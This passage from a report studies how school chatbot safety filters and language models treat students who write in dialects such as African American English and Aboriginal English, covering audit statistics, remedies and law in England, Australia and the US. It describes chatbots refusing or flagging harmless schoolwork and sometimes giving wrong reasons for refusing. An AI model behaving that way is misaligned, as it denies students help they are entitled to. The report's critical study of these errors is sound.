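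Enrolment records are less reliable for Aboriginal English, which they may list as "English". Suppose half the students at a school speak Aboriginal English, but the records identify only half of those speakers. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of messages from Aboriginal English speakers and 0.5% of everyone else's, the true dialect gap is 0.5 percentage points. Counting the unidentified speakers with everyone else would raise that group's rate to 0.67%, so the gap measured from the log would be only 0.33 points.

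## What refusals and worse answers do to learning

When a chatbot blocks a harmless question, the student loses the help they asked for and may spend time rewording the question. They may become less willing to ask again, or take the block as a sign that their English is improper. The chatbot can also send a false alert to a teacher or principal. No published study appears to have measured these harms among dialect speakers who use a school chatbot, so the evidence must come from related settings.

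| Possible harm | Closest evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Lost help on the task | Follows from the block itself | Certain for that message, but nobody has measured the effect on learning |
| Time spent rewording | University students' ChatGPT conversations | Good evidence that it happens, but no comparison by dialect |
| Less willingness to ask again | The same conversations, and research on social media users | Mixed |
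| A message that the student's English is improper | Experiments on writing feedback, and studies of human graders | Fairly good for feedback, none for refusals |
| A wrong alert to staff | Records from school monitoring software | Good evidence that many alerts are wrong, little on what they do to students |

### Rewording the question or giving up

How much learning a student loses from a refusal depends on what other help they have. A student in class can ask the teacher a minute later, while one doing homework alone at night may have to skip the exercise.

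*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed record of what students do after a refusal. It analyses 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates at one university, who donated their conversations from December 2022 to January 2024. The students used ordinary ChatGPT, not a school chatbot, and it typically refused because it could not do what they asked, such as look at an image.

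Some students got past a refusal by rephrasing their request. One pasted in a job interview question, "why are you qualified", and ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got a usable outline, so the refusal delayed the outline by two turns. Another student wanted to compare two pages of a colouring book, which ChatGPT could not see, and ended the conversation with an insult.

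Students who met more refusals in one week tended to use ChatGPT less the next week, and so did students who had to reword more. But students who met more refusals also went longer before they stopped using ChatGPT altogether. One likely reason is that heavy users send more messages and so meet more refusals. Both results are uncertain because the study had only 36 students.

Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of more use the following week. They often came after a student had pointed out a mistake and ChatGPT had corrected it. Ammari and colleagues argue that a student can contest a wrong answer this way but not a refusal, because the system does not treat a refusal as a failure. A student probably has even less chance of contesting a wrong block by a moderation filter, since the objection may go through the same filter.

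*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user escalates or stops interacting. The paper concerns emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations rather than schoolwork, but many filters return a fixed message, so a student who rewords a request unsuccessfully may see the same text several times.

A single frustrating refusal may do little lasting damage. Ammari and colleagues cite earlier research in which frustration was shorter-lived than boredom and less harmful to learning. The greater risk is probably to what education researchers call help-seeking, which includes noticing that one is stuck, deciding to ask and putting the problem into words. A student whose wording repeatedly fails has a reason to stop asking.

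### When the student gets no reason

Suppose a student types "My cousin killed me with a ruler" and the chatbot replies only "Let's talk about something else." The filter has misread "killed", and a different word would probably get the message through. A student for whom "killed" simply means "hit" has little chance of working this out, and may instead think the topic is off limits, the chatbot is broken or they did something wrong.

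Multilingual learners may be especially slow to suspect the filter, because they know their English contains mistakes and can easily assume that a mistake caused the block. A soft refusal encourages this assumption, since a request for "the full question" suggests that the student left something out. Nearly all the refusals that Haq and Saldías counted were soft.

Experience with the technology also matters. Ammari and colleagues cite a study, again not of school chatbots, in which people who knew language models well treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on, while novices found it unsettling.

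*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) describes a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts the platform had removed. Of these users, 37% did not understand why, 29% were frustrated and only 18% thought the removal appropriate. The findings may not apply to school chatbots, and many of the removals may have been justified. But the users who did not understand why their posts were removed could not have learned from the decision, even if it was correct.

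*Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) reviews research on social media users whose content was removed with a vague reason or none. The research found that these users could not tell which part of their language caused the removal, felt frustrated and helpless, and did not know how to take part afterwards. It did not study users of school chatbots.

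People who get no explanation often supply their own. In a study of social media users that *SoK* (2022) summarises, conservatives believed they had lost posts because liberals control the platforms, while Black and transgender users believed they had lost posts for expressing their identities. Some of them may have been right, but they had no way to check. A student who speaks AAE could similarly conclude that a school chatbot blocked them because of how they talk, whether or not dialect was a factor.

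Giving a reason for a refusal helps, within limits. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults a chatbot's replies to 18 general questions. Each group saw zero, two or four refusals among the replies, and some groups also saw a reason for each refusal. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction with refusals, no reason given | Satisfaction with refusals, reason given |
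|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Explanations brought a clear improvement when refusals were rare, but when refusals were more frequent, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. If school chatbots followed the same pattern, the students whose messages a filter blocks most would benefit least from explanations. But even two refusals in 18 is far more than a reasonable school filter should produce. The reasons given for refusing also concerned missing or conflicting information, not safety, and all the participants were fluent in English.

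Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. A student whose school chatbot refuses a question may therefore be tempted to switch to a less careful chatbot. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of refusals on safety grounds, found that people rated refusals higher when they came with an explanation, but still well below full answers.

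The content of the explanation also matters. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) reports that, in studies of social media, explaining why content was removed made the removal seem fairer and made people more likely to take part again. But *Who, Why, and How* (2026) reports in its review of the research that simply pointing users to general guidelines makes moderation seem less fair. A school chatbot that says "Your message broke our rules" may have the same effect, because it accuses the student without identifying the word that caused the refusal.

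*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined conversations in which people asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for programming help, and found that the models sometimes gave incorrect reasons for refusing. If a school chatbot did the same, a student could waste several attempts changing the wrong part of a message.

### The message that a student's English is improper

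A student whose message is refused in dialect but answered in Standard English can conclude that the dialect is "bad English", even without reading those words. How much this hurts probably depends on what the student has already heard from teachers.

Some of that experience is likely to be bad. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* (Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues) describes earlier experiments in which people marked essays down more for AAE grammar than for poor writing. GPT-4 was slightly less biased than the human graders but struggled to give targeted feedback, partly because it misidentified parts of speech. These experiments tested essay marking, not school chatbots.

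Teachers can also be too gentle. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) reviews research which found that teachers tend to overpraise minority students' writing and hold back substantive criticism, and that white teachers are especially likely to do this, for fear of appearing racist. Other studies found lowered expectations of English learners. A dialect speaker may therefore get too much grammar correction from one teacher and too little criticism of ideas from another, without learning from either how good the argument is.

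*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight models also favoured Standard English, even when the user wrote in AAE. This need not be an insult, since schools examine students in Standard English and many students may want to see their ideas expressed in it. Offering a Standard English version when asked is also different from blocking the student's original text.

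### How answers differ when the chatbot does reply

Unequal treatment can continue after a message passes every filter. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They collected letters, text messages and social media posts in ten varieties of English: standard American and British English, AAE, and Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. Native speakers of each variety then used five-point scales to rate the models' replies to texts in that variety.

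GPT-3.5's replies to nonstandard varieties scored on average 25% higher for demeaning content, 19% higher for stereotyping, 15% higher for condescension and 9% lower for comprehension than its replies to the two standard varieties. AAE speakers, however, did not find the replies more stereotyping and gave some of the lowest ratings for demeaning content. Speakers of nonstandard varieties still rated the replies as 10% more respectful on average, perhaps because they associate Standard English with respect.

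The texts differed in content as well as dialect, and each variety had different raters, so dialect may not explain all of these differences. Replying in the user's variety did not solve the problem. When the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to imitate the writer's style, its replies showed more stereotyping and less comprehension. GPT-4's replies showed better comprehension but more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. One AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots producing AAE at all.

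### Accuracy and difficulty of explanations

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) held the content of the questions constant. They had a language model rewrite 2,850 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects and 1,333 logic questions in AAE, using 11 grammatical features. Seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, then answered the original and AAE versions and explained their reasoning.

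The table shows how the results changed when the question was in AAE. The first four columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last gives the change in the Flesch reading ease score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher for text with shorter sentences and words.

| Model | Science and maths | Social science | Humanities | Logic | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | −7.6 | −14.2 | −11.7 | −1.8 | +8.0 |
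| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −5.8 | −8.0 | −7.6 | −1.7 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8.7 | −12.3 | −14.6 | −2.9 | +11.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −7.0 | −11.2 | −11.6 | −0.7 | +8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −9.2 | −9.8 | −11.6 | −6.5 | +4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −9.0 | −15.3 | −10.4 | −6.6 | +11.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −3.8 | −6.4 | −4.3 | −6.7 | +4.6 |

Accuracy was lower on the AAE version in every comparison. For GPT-4 Turbo, the drop in social science means about one extra wrong answer in every seven questions, a far larger disadvantage than a gap of one percentage point in refusals. Students may not notice the wrong answers, because they are usually worded as confidently as right ones. The models also answered the AAE version less consistently when the researchers asked the same question ten times.

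Some of the drop may come from the rewriting, which probably changed the meaning of a few questions. When the team converted the AAE questions back into Standard English, 93.7% kept the same meaning, so this is unlikely to explain a 14-point drop. A greater uncertainty is whether students write exam questions in AAE. AAE speakers rated the rewritten sentences as realistic, but few students would phrase a formal exam question that way, and those who paste one from a worksheet would send it in Standard English.

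The simpler explanations are harder to judge. An eight-point rise in reading ease is equivalent to shortening sentences by about eight words, or using about one fewer syllable in every ten words. Zhou and colleagues worry that AAE speakers get oversimplified explanations. But GPT-4 Turbo's explanations were difficult in both versions, so a Year 9 student might well prefer the simpler one. The simpler version would be a disadvantage only if it left out something the student needed.

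### Marking maths answers in AAE

Siedahmed and colleagues found no such gap when they used real students' work. They took 394 written answers from ASSISTments, an American online maths homework platform. The answers came from 75 schools, mostly in the South, and each contained one of four features of AAE, such as habitual "be" or a double negative. A researcher rewrote only that feature in Standard English, and GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4.

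The AAE versions scored 0.02 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from a disadvantage of 0.13 points to an advantage of 0.09. A loss of 0.13 points on every question would lower a student's total by about 3% of the available marks, so the study rules out a large penalty but not a small one.

This result does not contradict the study by Zhou and colleagues, because changing one feature in a short answer is a much weaker test than rewriting a whole question with up to 11 features. Many of the "standard" versions still contained other dialect forms and misspellings. At least one replacement changed the mathematics. In AAE, "No one can't pay no more than 12$" means that nobody can pay more than $12, but the researcher changed it to "any one can pay more than 12$".

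The team also tried telling GPT-4o not to penalise AAE. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the standardised ones. However, the new instructions also no longer required a "complete explanation" for a top score. That change could have raised both sets of scores, so the experiment does not show that the sentence about AAE made the marking fairer.

### Feedback that changes with the student's label

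A chatbot may also have information about the student that isn't in the message. Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. For each essay, they changed only a sentence describing the student. The experiment tested general models with a teacher's instructions, not a chatbot in use at a school.

When a student was described as an English language learner, the feedback used words such as "spelling", "verb" and "tense" more often, and words such as "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" less often. The 20 words most typical of this feedback rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of all the words counted, a 78% increase. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers chose those words for being more common in this feedback. The change in subject matter is more informative, because it means the student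 gets less help with the argument of the same essay.

Some attention to language would be reasonable for a student who is still learning English, but the models responded similarly to students described as Hispanic, a label that does not indicate how well a student knows English. They advised one such student to "use standard English spelling and grammar". Students described as Black got more praise and fewer comments on grammar, evidence and unclear wording than students described as white. Researchers have found that some teachers withhold criticism in a similar way. Names that suggested a student's race had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels.

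Sparks (2026) points out in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing* that none of the four models is recent. Sparks also interviewed a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who uses an AI writing coach she designed. She gives it her marking criteria and a goal, such as writing four or five sentences instead of three, and leaves out personal descriptions of her students.

### Dialect stereotypes in word probabilities

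Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah, a student at Dalhousie University in Canada, grew up in Bangladesh speaking a local dialect that many people looked down on. He told Dal News that when he spoke, people guessed where he was from and then made assumptions about his education (*Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). He and his supervisor, Rita Orji, tested whether language models make similar associations.

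Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used 260 sentences, each in Standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They asked ten open-weight models to describe the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured the probability of adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady". For each adjective they calculated:

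*q* = (score after the dialect sentence) − (score after the Standard American sentence)

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so a *q* of 0.18 means the adjective was about 20% more likely after the dialect sentence. For negative adjectives, the average *q* was 0.154 for AAE (about 17% more likely), 0.123 for Nigerian Pidgin (13% more likely) and −0.167 for Nigerian Standard English (15% less likely). The models linked AAE especially with "unstable" and "shady", and Nigerian Pidgin with "corrupt" and "foreign".

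These effects are small. Dialect shifted the probabilities only modestly more than replacing "the person who likes red" with "the person who likes blue" did. Some changes were hard to read as stereotypes. In the tenant setting, for example, Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of "reliable" more than that of "unreliable".

When judging people as neighbours and as roommates, the models were less likely to use negative adjectives for speakers of Nigerian Standard English than for speakers of Standard American English. This is the main reason the combined average fell below zero. The figures therefore do not support Abdullah and Orji's conclusion that the models become biased against Nigerian Standard English speakers in these two settings.

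A model that associates AAE with "unstable" might be more likely to treat an AAE speaker's message as a threat. But this study was about housing, not schools, and it measured the probability of words rather than how a model responds. The experiments that measured refusals found at most a small gap for AAE.

### Wrong alerts and missed danger

Records from Lawrence, Kansas, show that school staff do receive wrong alerts. Those alerts came from monitoring software, not a school chatbot, and the published figures do not show how wrong alerts affected students' schoolwork. A chatbot that sends its notifications to the principal, as EdChat does by default, could at least embarrass a student over a harmless maths question.

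Lawrence officials also credit their software with catching real threats of suicide or violence. This is a strong argument for strict filters, because missing a threat could lead to a death, while a wrong flag may waste only a minute. Suppose students in a district send 100,000 harmless messages and 20 that disclose real danger. The district raises its filter's cut-off, which lowers the false positive rate from 1% to 0.5% and the share of disclosures detected from 90% to 80%. Wrong flags fall from 1,000 to 500 and missed disclosures rise from two to four, so the district avoids 250 wrong flags for each extra disclosure it misses.

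Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens after a flag. If a student only has to reword a question, most parents would probably accept 250 wrong flags to find one more child in danger. It is less clear that they would if each flag led to a call from the principal. The calculation also leaves out which students are wrongly flagged. If most of them are dialect speakers, those students bear most of the burden of a safeguard that benefits everyone.

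They may also get less protection from it. In the test by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's filter missed slightly more harmful prompts in most of the dialects than in Standard English. Those prompts were requests for pictures, not messages to a school chatbot. But if filters also miss more disclosures of self-harm in these dialects, even more of these students would go without help.

Wrong flags could make danger harder to detect. *Who, Why, and How* cites research in which moderation on social media led people to participate less or switch to coded language. Students might react the same way, although no study appears to have tested this with a school chatbot. A student who has seen the chatbot block "deadly" twice may decide not to type "I been winyarn all week", leaving the filter no message in which to detect the student's distress.

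## How unequal blocking can be measured and reduced

An education department, a supplier or a university could measure a school chatbot's dialect gap by sending the finished product pairs of prompts that make the same request in standard and nonstandard dialect. Most published experiments test a single filter or model. Testing the whole product would count unanswered prompts whichever layer stopped them, including blocks like those on Skill Struck's monster stories, which never reached the language model.

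### Running the audit

Auditors first need harmless requests like those students make. They could take old questions from the chatbot's log and remove personal details, or ask classes to write some. Most should be ordinary schoolwork. A smaller set should cover subjects close to a filter's cut-off, such as *Macbeth*, the Holocaust and puberty. Auditors should report the two sets separately, since borderline questions would inflate the overall blocking rate.

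Native speakers, preferably young people from the communities the school serves, then write the dialect versions. Each should write what they would type to a chatbot, which may be Standard English with one word changed. Using many writers avoids the problem in the experiment by Haq and Saldías, where one invented sentence represented all of Singlish. A second speaker checks that each version sounds natural and keeps the original meaning. Auditors also need a version in casual Standard English to separate the effect of dialect from that of informality. For multilingual learners, the extra versions would be in learner's English and in a mixture of languages.

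The auditors send every version from a test account with the same settings as a real student's. They start a new conversation each time and shuffle the order. They finish within a few days to reduce the chance that the supplier updates the product partway through. Language models can answer the same message differently, so the auditors should send each one several times. Staff need to know which account is the test account, or the audit will set off welfare calls.

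For each message, the auditors record hard refusals, soft refusals, silent refusals and staff alerts separately, since one message can have two outcomes, such as a good answer for the student and an alert to the principal. Soft refusals need human judges, who should not know which version of the question was sent. The auditors can hide this by showing the judges the Standard English version beside every reply.

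Finally, the auditors repeat the test with harmful requests and messages that disclose danger, which adults write with advice from counsellors. Without this step, a supplier could close the gap in wrong flags by switching the filter off.

### How many messages it takes

Wrong flags are rare, so an audit needs a lot of messages. Let *p* be the false positive rate for the dialect and *q* the rate for Standard English. The number of independent messages needed in each group is about:

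7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The 7.85 comes from the convention of giving an audit an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

| Standard English rate | Dialect rate | Messages per group | Expected wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 1,460 | 3 and 15 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,670 | 23 and 47 |
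| 0.2% | 0.4% | 11,700 | 23 and 47 |

The message counts are large because detecting a doubling takes about 70 wrong flags in all (last column), and a more accurate filter needs more messages to produce them. The count in the first row is slightly too low because it is based on only three flags. A standard correction for small counts raises it to about 1,700 messages.

Testing each message in both Standard English and dialect can reduce the sample needed. If the filter also flags the dialect version of every message it flags in Standard English, about 980 pairs are enough to distinguish a 0.2% flag rate from a 1% rate. If flags on the two versions are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the sample. Harmful messages require much smaller samples because their detection rates are far from zero. Distinguishing 90% detection from 80% takes about 200 messages per group.

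All these figures assume independent messages, but flags cluster by student, since someone who writes "deadly" once will probably write it again. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of messages from each student and *r* is the correlation between flags on two messages by the same student. If *r* is 0.05, the 1,460 messages become about 2,850 from about 140 students at 20 messages each, or about 16,000 from 80 students at 200 messages each. Collecting a few messages each from many students is therefore more efficient than collecting a year's worth from one class. The same correction applies if one volunteer writes hundreds of the dialect versions.

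Few schools could collect this many messages alone. A state education department could, and so could a supplier with customers in many districts.

### Labelling children by dialect

Auditing real logs requires information about individual children, because someone has to decide which messages are in Aboriginal English or AAE, whereas an audit can use messages written for the purpose without any such information. Dialect often reveals ethnicity, and at a school with six Aboriginal students, a table of flags by dialect could nearly identify them. A dialect label can also change how software treats a student, as it did in the feedback experiment by Tan and colleagues.

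Consent is a weak safeguard here. The Australian Human Rights Commission points out in *Utilising ethical AI in the Australian Education System* (2023) that children have no real option but to use a tool once their school adopts it. The commission also cites United Nations guidance that governments should outlaw commercial profiling of children based on their actual or inferred characteristics. A fairness audit is not commercial profiling, but a dialect label left in a supplier's database could later be used for it.

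In England, the Department for Education expects products to store only the personal data they need for monitoring and safeguarding, and to use it for nothing else. A cautious supplier could conclude that it isn't allowed to check its logs for unequal blocking by dialect, even though this would test whether the safeguarding works.

Auditors can reduce the risk by labelling a sample of messages instead of students. They still need a code showing which messages came from the same student, but the school can keep the key, and the auditors can delete the labels after publishing state-wide totals. This method cannot show whether the same few children get most of the wrong flags. Families and community organisations should have a say in whether that question justifies a more intrusive study.

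### Remedies and their cost in missed harm

A supplier that finds a gap can change the filter, what happens after a flag, or the language model. Suppliers that build their own classifiers can use balanced training data or adversarial training, but most school suppliers buy theirs.

The quickest change is to raise the cut-off. In the imaginary district described earlier, with 100,000 harmless messages and 20 disclosures of danger, this halved the wrong flags but doubled the missed disclosures. A supplier can miss fewer disclosures by raising the cut-off for profanity or violence but not for self-harm. Raising it only for dialect speakers would require the software to guess each child's dialect, and a wrong guess could seriously harm a child in danger.

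A more promising approach is to have a second model recheck each flagged message alongside the assignment and earlier conversation. MagicSchool reported a reduction to about a third, which the table applies to the imaginary district, assuming that the second model also wrongly clears 5% of the real disclosures it checks. The lower cut-off in the last row flags 2% of harmless messages and catches 95% of disclosures.

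| Arrangement | Wrong flags | Missed disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 1,000 | 2 |
| Higher cut-off | 500 | 4 |
| Original cut-off, then a second check | 333 | 2.9 |
| Lower cut-off, then a second check | 667 | 2 |

In the last row, the district has a third fewer wrong flags than it started with and misses no more disclosures than before. A second check can't recover a message that the first filter let through, so the first filter has to be more sensitive to make up for the disclosures that the second check wrongly dismisses. The result depends on the invented rates, and a supplier would have to measure its own rates.

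The second model may also be more accurate for some students than for others. Suppose the first filter wrongly flags 1% of dialect messages and 0.5% of Standard English ones, and the second model clears half of the wrongly flagged dialect messages and four-fifths of the Standard English ones. The rates of wrong flags fall to 0.5% and 0.1%. Both groups get fewer wrong flags, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 percentage points, but dialect speakers are now wrongly flagged at five times the rate of their classmates, up from twice the rate. Students can also fake context by claiming that a threat is for a short story.

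A person could check each flag before an alert goes to the principal. This would spare students embarrassing calls home, but it would also delay alerts, which is dangerous if a student has written about a suicide plan, though harmless if the flag is for a swear word. A sensible compromise is to send the most serious alerts immediately and have someone review the rest. The reviewer would need to know the local variety of English or be able to ask someone who does.

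Telling students why a message was blocked may change what they write next, although it does not immediately change what the filter catches. Students who learn that a particular word alerts the principal can avoid it, including those who are hiding real distress. The chatbot could therefore name the word when it blocks profanity, but for self-harm it could name only the general concern, offer help and ask whether it has misunderstood. If the student says it has, that should not automatically cancel the alert, since a frightened student may deny being in distress.

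An appeal button would let students send a blocked message to a person or a second model for review. If a person decides, few harmful messages get through, and each successful appeal gives the supplier a confirmed mistake to learn from. But the students who most need the button may be the least likely to press it, because they assume their English was at fault. A supplier that measured its dialect gap from appeals would then underestimate it.

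Refusals by the language model need other remedies. Stating a student's identity changed refusal rates in several experiments, so suppliers should leave unnecessary descriptions of the student out of the prompt. Removing ethnicity or home language will probably reduce safety very little, but removing age could reduce it more, because a model may need to know that it is talking to a child. Switching models can also help, if someone repeats the audit afterwards.

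### England's product safety standards

England has some of the most detailed official expectations for school chatbots. The Department for Education published its product safety standards in January 2025 and updated them on January 19, 2026. During the update, more than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions about AI, according to the department's slides, *Generative AI in Education* (2026).

Several of the standards are relevant to dialect. Products should catch misspellings and abbreviations and explain each block to the student. They should also detect prohibited content "across multiple languages", judge it by the context of the conversation, and adjust to users' needs, such as special educational needs. Suppliers should test products with "a diverse and realistic range of potential users", and test new versions again before release.

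The full text sets no limit on wrong blocks. The reports it specifies cover attempts to access prohibited content but not how many flags were mistaken, and it specifies no figures by language, dialect or ethnicity. Suppliers must have a formal complaints procedure, but it is described as a way to resolve safety issues with the software, and a student whose algebra question was blocked might not think to use it. A product could therefore meet every standard while wrongly blocking one group of students five times as often as another, unless the supplier's own testing revealed the problem.

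Some of the standards may even increase wrong flags. The Department for Education wants products to look for signs of distress such as negative emotional language, mentions of conditions such as anxiety, and sudden bursts of help-seeking or night-time use. A student who does homework late because the house is noisy, and who writes "shame" for "embarrassed", would show two of these signs. The department also wants products to report students who paste text into an answer box instead of writing a response, which could count against a multilingual learner who drafts in a translation program.

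Separate statutory guidance on keeping children safe does tell schools to be careful that "over blocking" does not unreasonably restrict what children can be taught online. The online safety charity SWGfL builds on this in its draft *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), which asks filter providers to explain how they avoid over-blocking. Both documents mainly concern web filters, and neither gives a number.

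The product standards are guidance. SWGfL described the 2025 version as non-statutory, and the current one is still phrased as what the department expects. Schools have binding duties under the Equality Act 2010, which bans indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination is applying the same rule to everyone when it puts people of one race at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Protecting children is a legitimate aim, so a dispute over a filter would probably depend on whether a fairer one was available. The department is working with the University of Oxford, through *Call for Submissions*, to gather examples of what the standards mean in practice, and a wrongly blocked dialect message would be a useful example.

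### Australian rules

Australia's education ministers adopted a national framework for generative AI in schools in 2023. Under the framework, schools should use these tools in ways that minimise unfair discrimination, but its principles are broad and it sets no error rate for filters. While the framework was in draft, the Australian Human Rights Commission warned that it would achieve little without funding and training for school staff.

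The commission wanted the best interests of the child to be the main test for every policy on AI in schools. Under the children's rights principles it cites, those interests include seeking and receiving information as well as protection from harm, so the test does not automatically favour stricter filters. Under the same principles, adults should ask children for their views instead of assuming them, so Aboriginal students could reasonably expect to be consulted about a filter that screens their English.

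Families might be able to challenge unequal blocking under the Racial Discrimination Act 1975. The Act covers unreasonable requirements that apply to everyone but that people of a particular race or ethnic origin cannot meet, if those requirements impair their rights. A lawyer might argue that a chatbot that answers only Standard English imposes such a requirement. The department would reply that students can reword their messages or ask a teacher, and that the filter protects them. No court appears to have decided a case like this, and without published flag rates for Aboriginal English, a family would have little evidence.

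### American rules after July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, a large dialect gap could have been enough to start a US federal civil rights investigation. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Regulations under it also covered disparate impact, where a neutral policy unintentionally harms one group more than another. If a filter wrongly flagged far more Black students than white ones, the school might have had to show that the filter was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

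The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) removed those provisions, effective July 24. The department's civil rights office now pursues only intentional discrimination and harassment. The change matters more because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens have no right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to the government (Education Week, 2026).

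The U.S. Department of Education argues that the old rules let demographic data alone prove a violation and pushed schools into racial balancing. Sixty civil rights and education groups objected in the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026) that the change permits policies that disproportionately harm students of some races. The department's argument is weakest for software, because a supplier can fix a filter that misreads "deadly" without treating any student differently. A school worried about its suspension figures, by contrast, might be tempted to treat individual students differently by race.

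According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), states including California, New York and Illinois may still hold institutions responsible for unintended effects. The firm also expected lawsuits against the new rule, partly because the department issued it without asking for public comment.

The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 is less familiar but may fit dialect better. It requires school authorities to take "appropriate action to overcome language barriers" that impede students' equal participation in lessons, and it lets individuals sue. Eleven Black children from a housing project in Ann Arbor, Michigan, sued under it and won in *Martin Luther King Junior Elementary School Children v. Ann Arbor School District* (1979). Judge Joiner found that the children's dialect became a barrier when teachers ignored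 it while teaching them to read Standard English. It was not a barrier in itself, because the children and their teachers understood each other. He ordered the school board to help teachers recognise the dialect and use that knowledge. He also held that the children did not have to prove a discriminatory purpose, an interpretation supported by a Michigan Law Review note, *Black English*.

The Ann Arbor case supports arguments on both sides of a dispute over a chatbot. A filter that cannot understand AAE seems a more literal language barrier than the one in that case. Joiner also judged the board by the knowledge reasonably available to it, and school boards today have years of published research on dialect errors. But he left teaching methods to educators and ordered only training and guidance for teachers. A district could argue that an optional homework chatbot is not part of its lessons,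 or that auditing the filter is appropriate action. The decision also came from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it.

Families now have less official guidance on these duties. In 2025, the government withdrew a 2015 letter on English learners, and The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026) reported in November that it had also withdrawn other documents, including some on English learners. Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the laws behind it. Officials told Education Week (2025) that the 2015 letter had been too prescriptive, but that states must still follow federal law.

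### A bias test before the contract

In September 2026, The Hechinger Report, an education news site, published a proposal by Shauna Knox to bar AI tools that teach, assess or track children from school contracts until they pass a bias test. Knox is a former U.S. Department of Education specialist who now runs a company focused on Black families. An evaluator would submit nearly identical student work, varying the student's name, background and speech patterns, and compare the tool's responses. Districts would add this test to the privacy checks that most already make before buying software, and repeat it while students use the tool. According to Knox, no state requires districts to test for bias.

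The main advantage of testing before a sale is that the supplier then has a strong reason to fix the filter, whereas a family that complains has to show a pattern that only the supplier can see. Testing also gives districts an alternative to trusting a product unchecked or banning it. In the month of the proposal, New York City imposed a one-year ban on generative AI for students up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles blocked it for all students on district devices. A ban treats every dialect alike only because it refuses everyone, and students with phones can switch to chatbots that no school has checked.

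As outlined, however, the test could miss unequal blocking. It compares how a tool responds to student work, so an evaluator who looked only at grades and feedback would not notice blocks or alerts. Changing the name, background and dialect together would also make it hard to tell which of them caused a difference, and the remedy depends on the cause.

The pass mark is a bigger problem. If a tool passes whenever the evaluator finds no statistically significant gap, a careless test is easier to pass than a careful one. With 300 messages per group, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of dialect messages and 0.2% of Standard English ones would pass more than three times out of four. It would be better to require the supplier to show that the gap is below a stated limit, so that a supplier with too little evidence fails. If the limit were half a percentage point, a filter that wrongly flags 0.2% of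 messages in both groups would need about 1,250 messages per group to have an 80% chance of passing.

Cost is also a fair objection. Knox concedes that almost no district has the staff, training or technology to examine tools properly, and small suppliers would struggle to pay for a separate test in each of several thousand districts. A state or a group of districts could run one test and share the results. The evaluators would have to keep most of the messages secret and replace them regularly, or suppliers would tune their filters to the test. They would also have to choose which dialects to include, and speakers of the omitted dialects might be worse off than before if schools assumed that a filter that passed the test worked fairly for all students.

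Districts have a reason to test even without a new law. Nixon Peabody advises institutions that data showing consistent treatment can be their best defence against a claim of intentional discrimination. But a district might also fear finding a gap, because it would then have to explain why it kept the tool. A contract could address this by giving the supplier a fixed period, say 60 days, to correct any gap above the limit, and requiring it to show that the corrected filter still detects as many real disclosures in every dialect tested.
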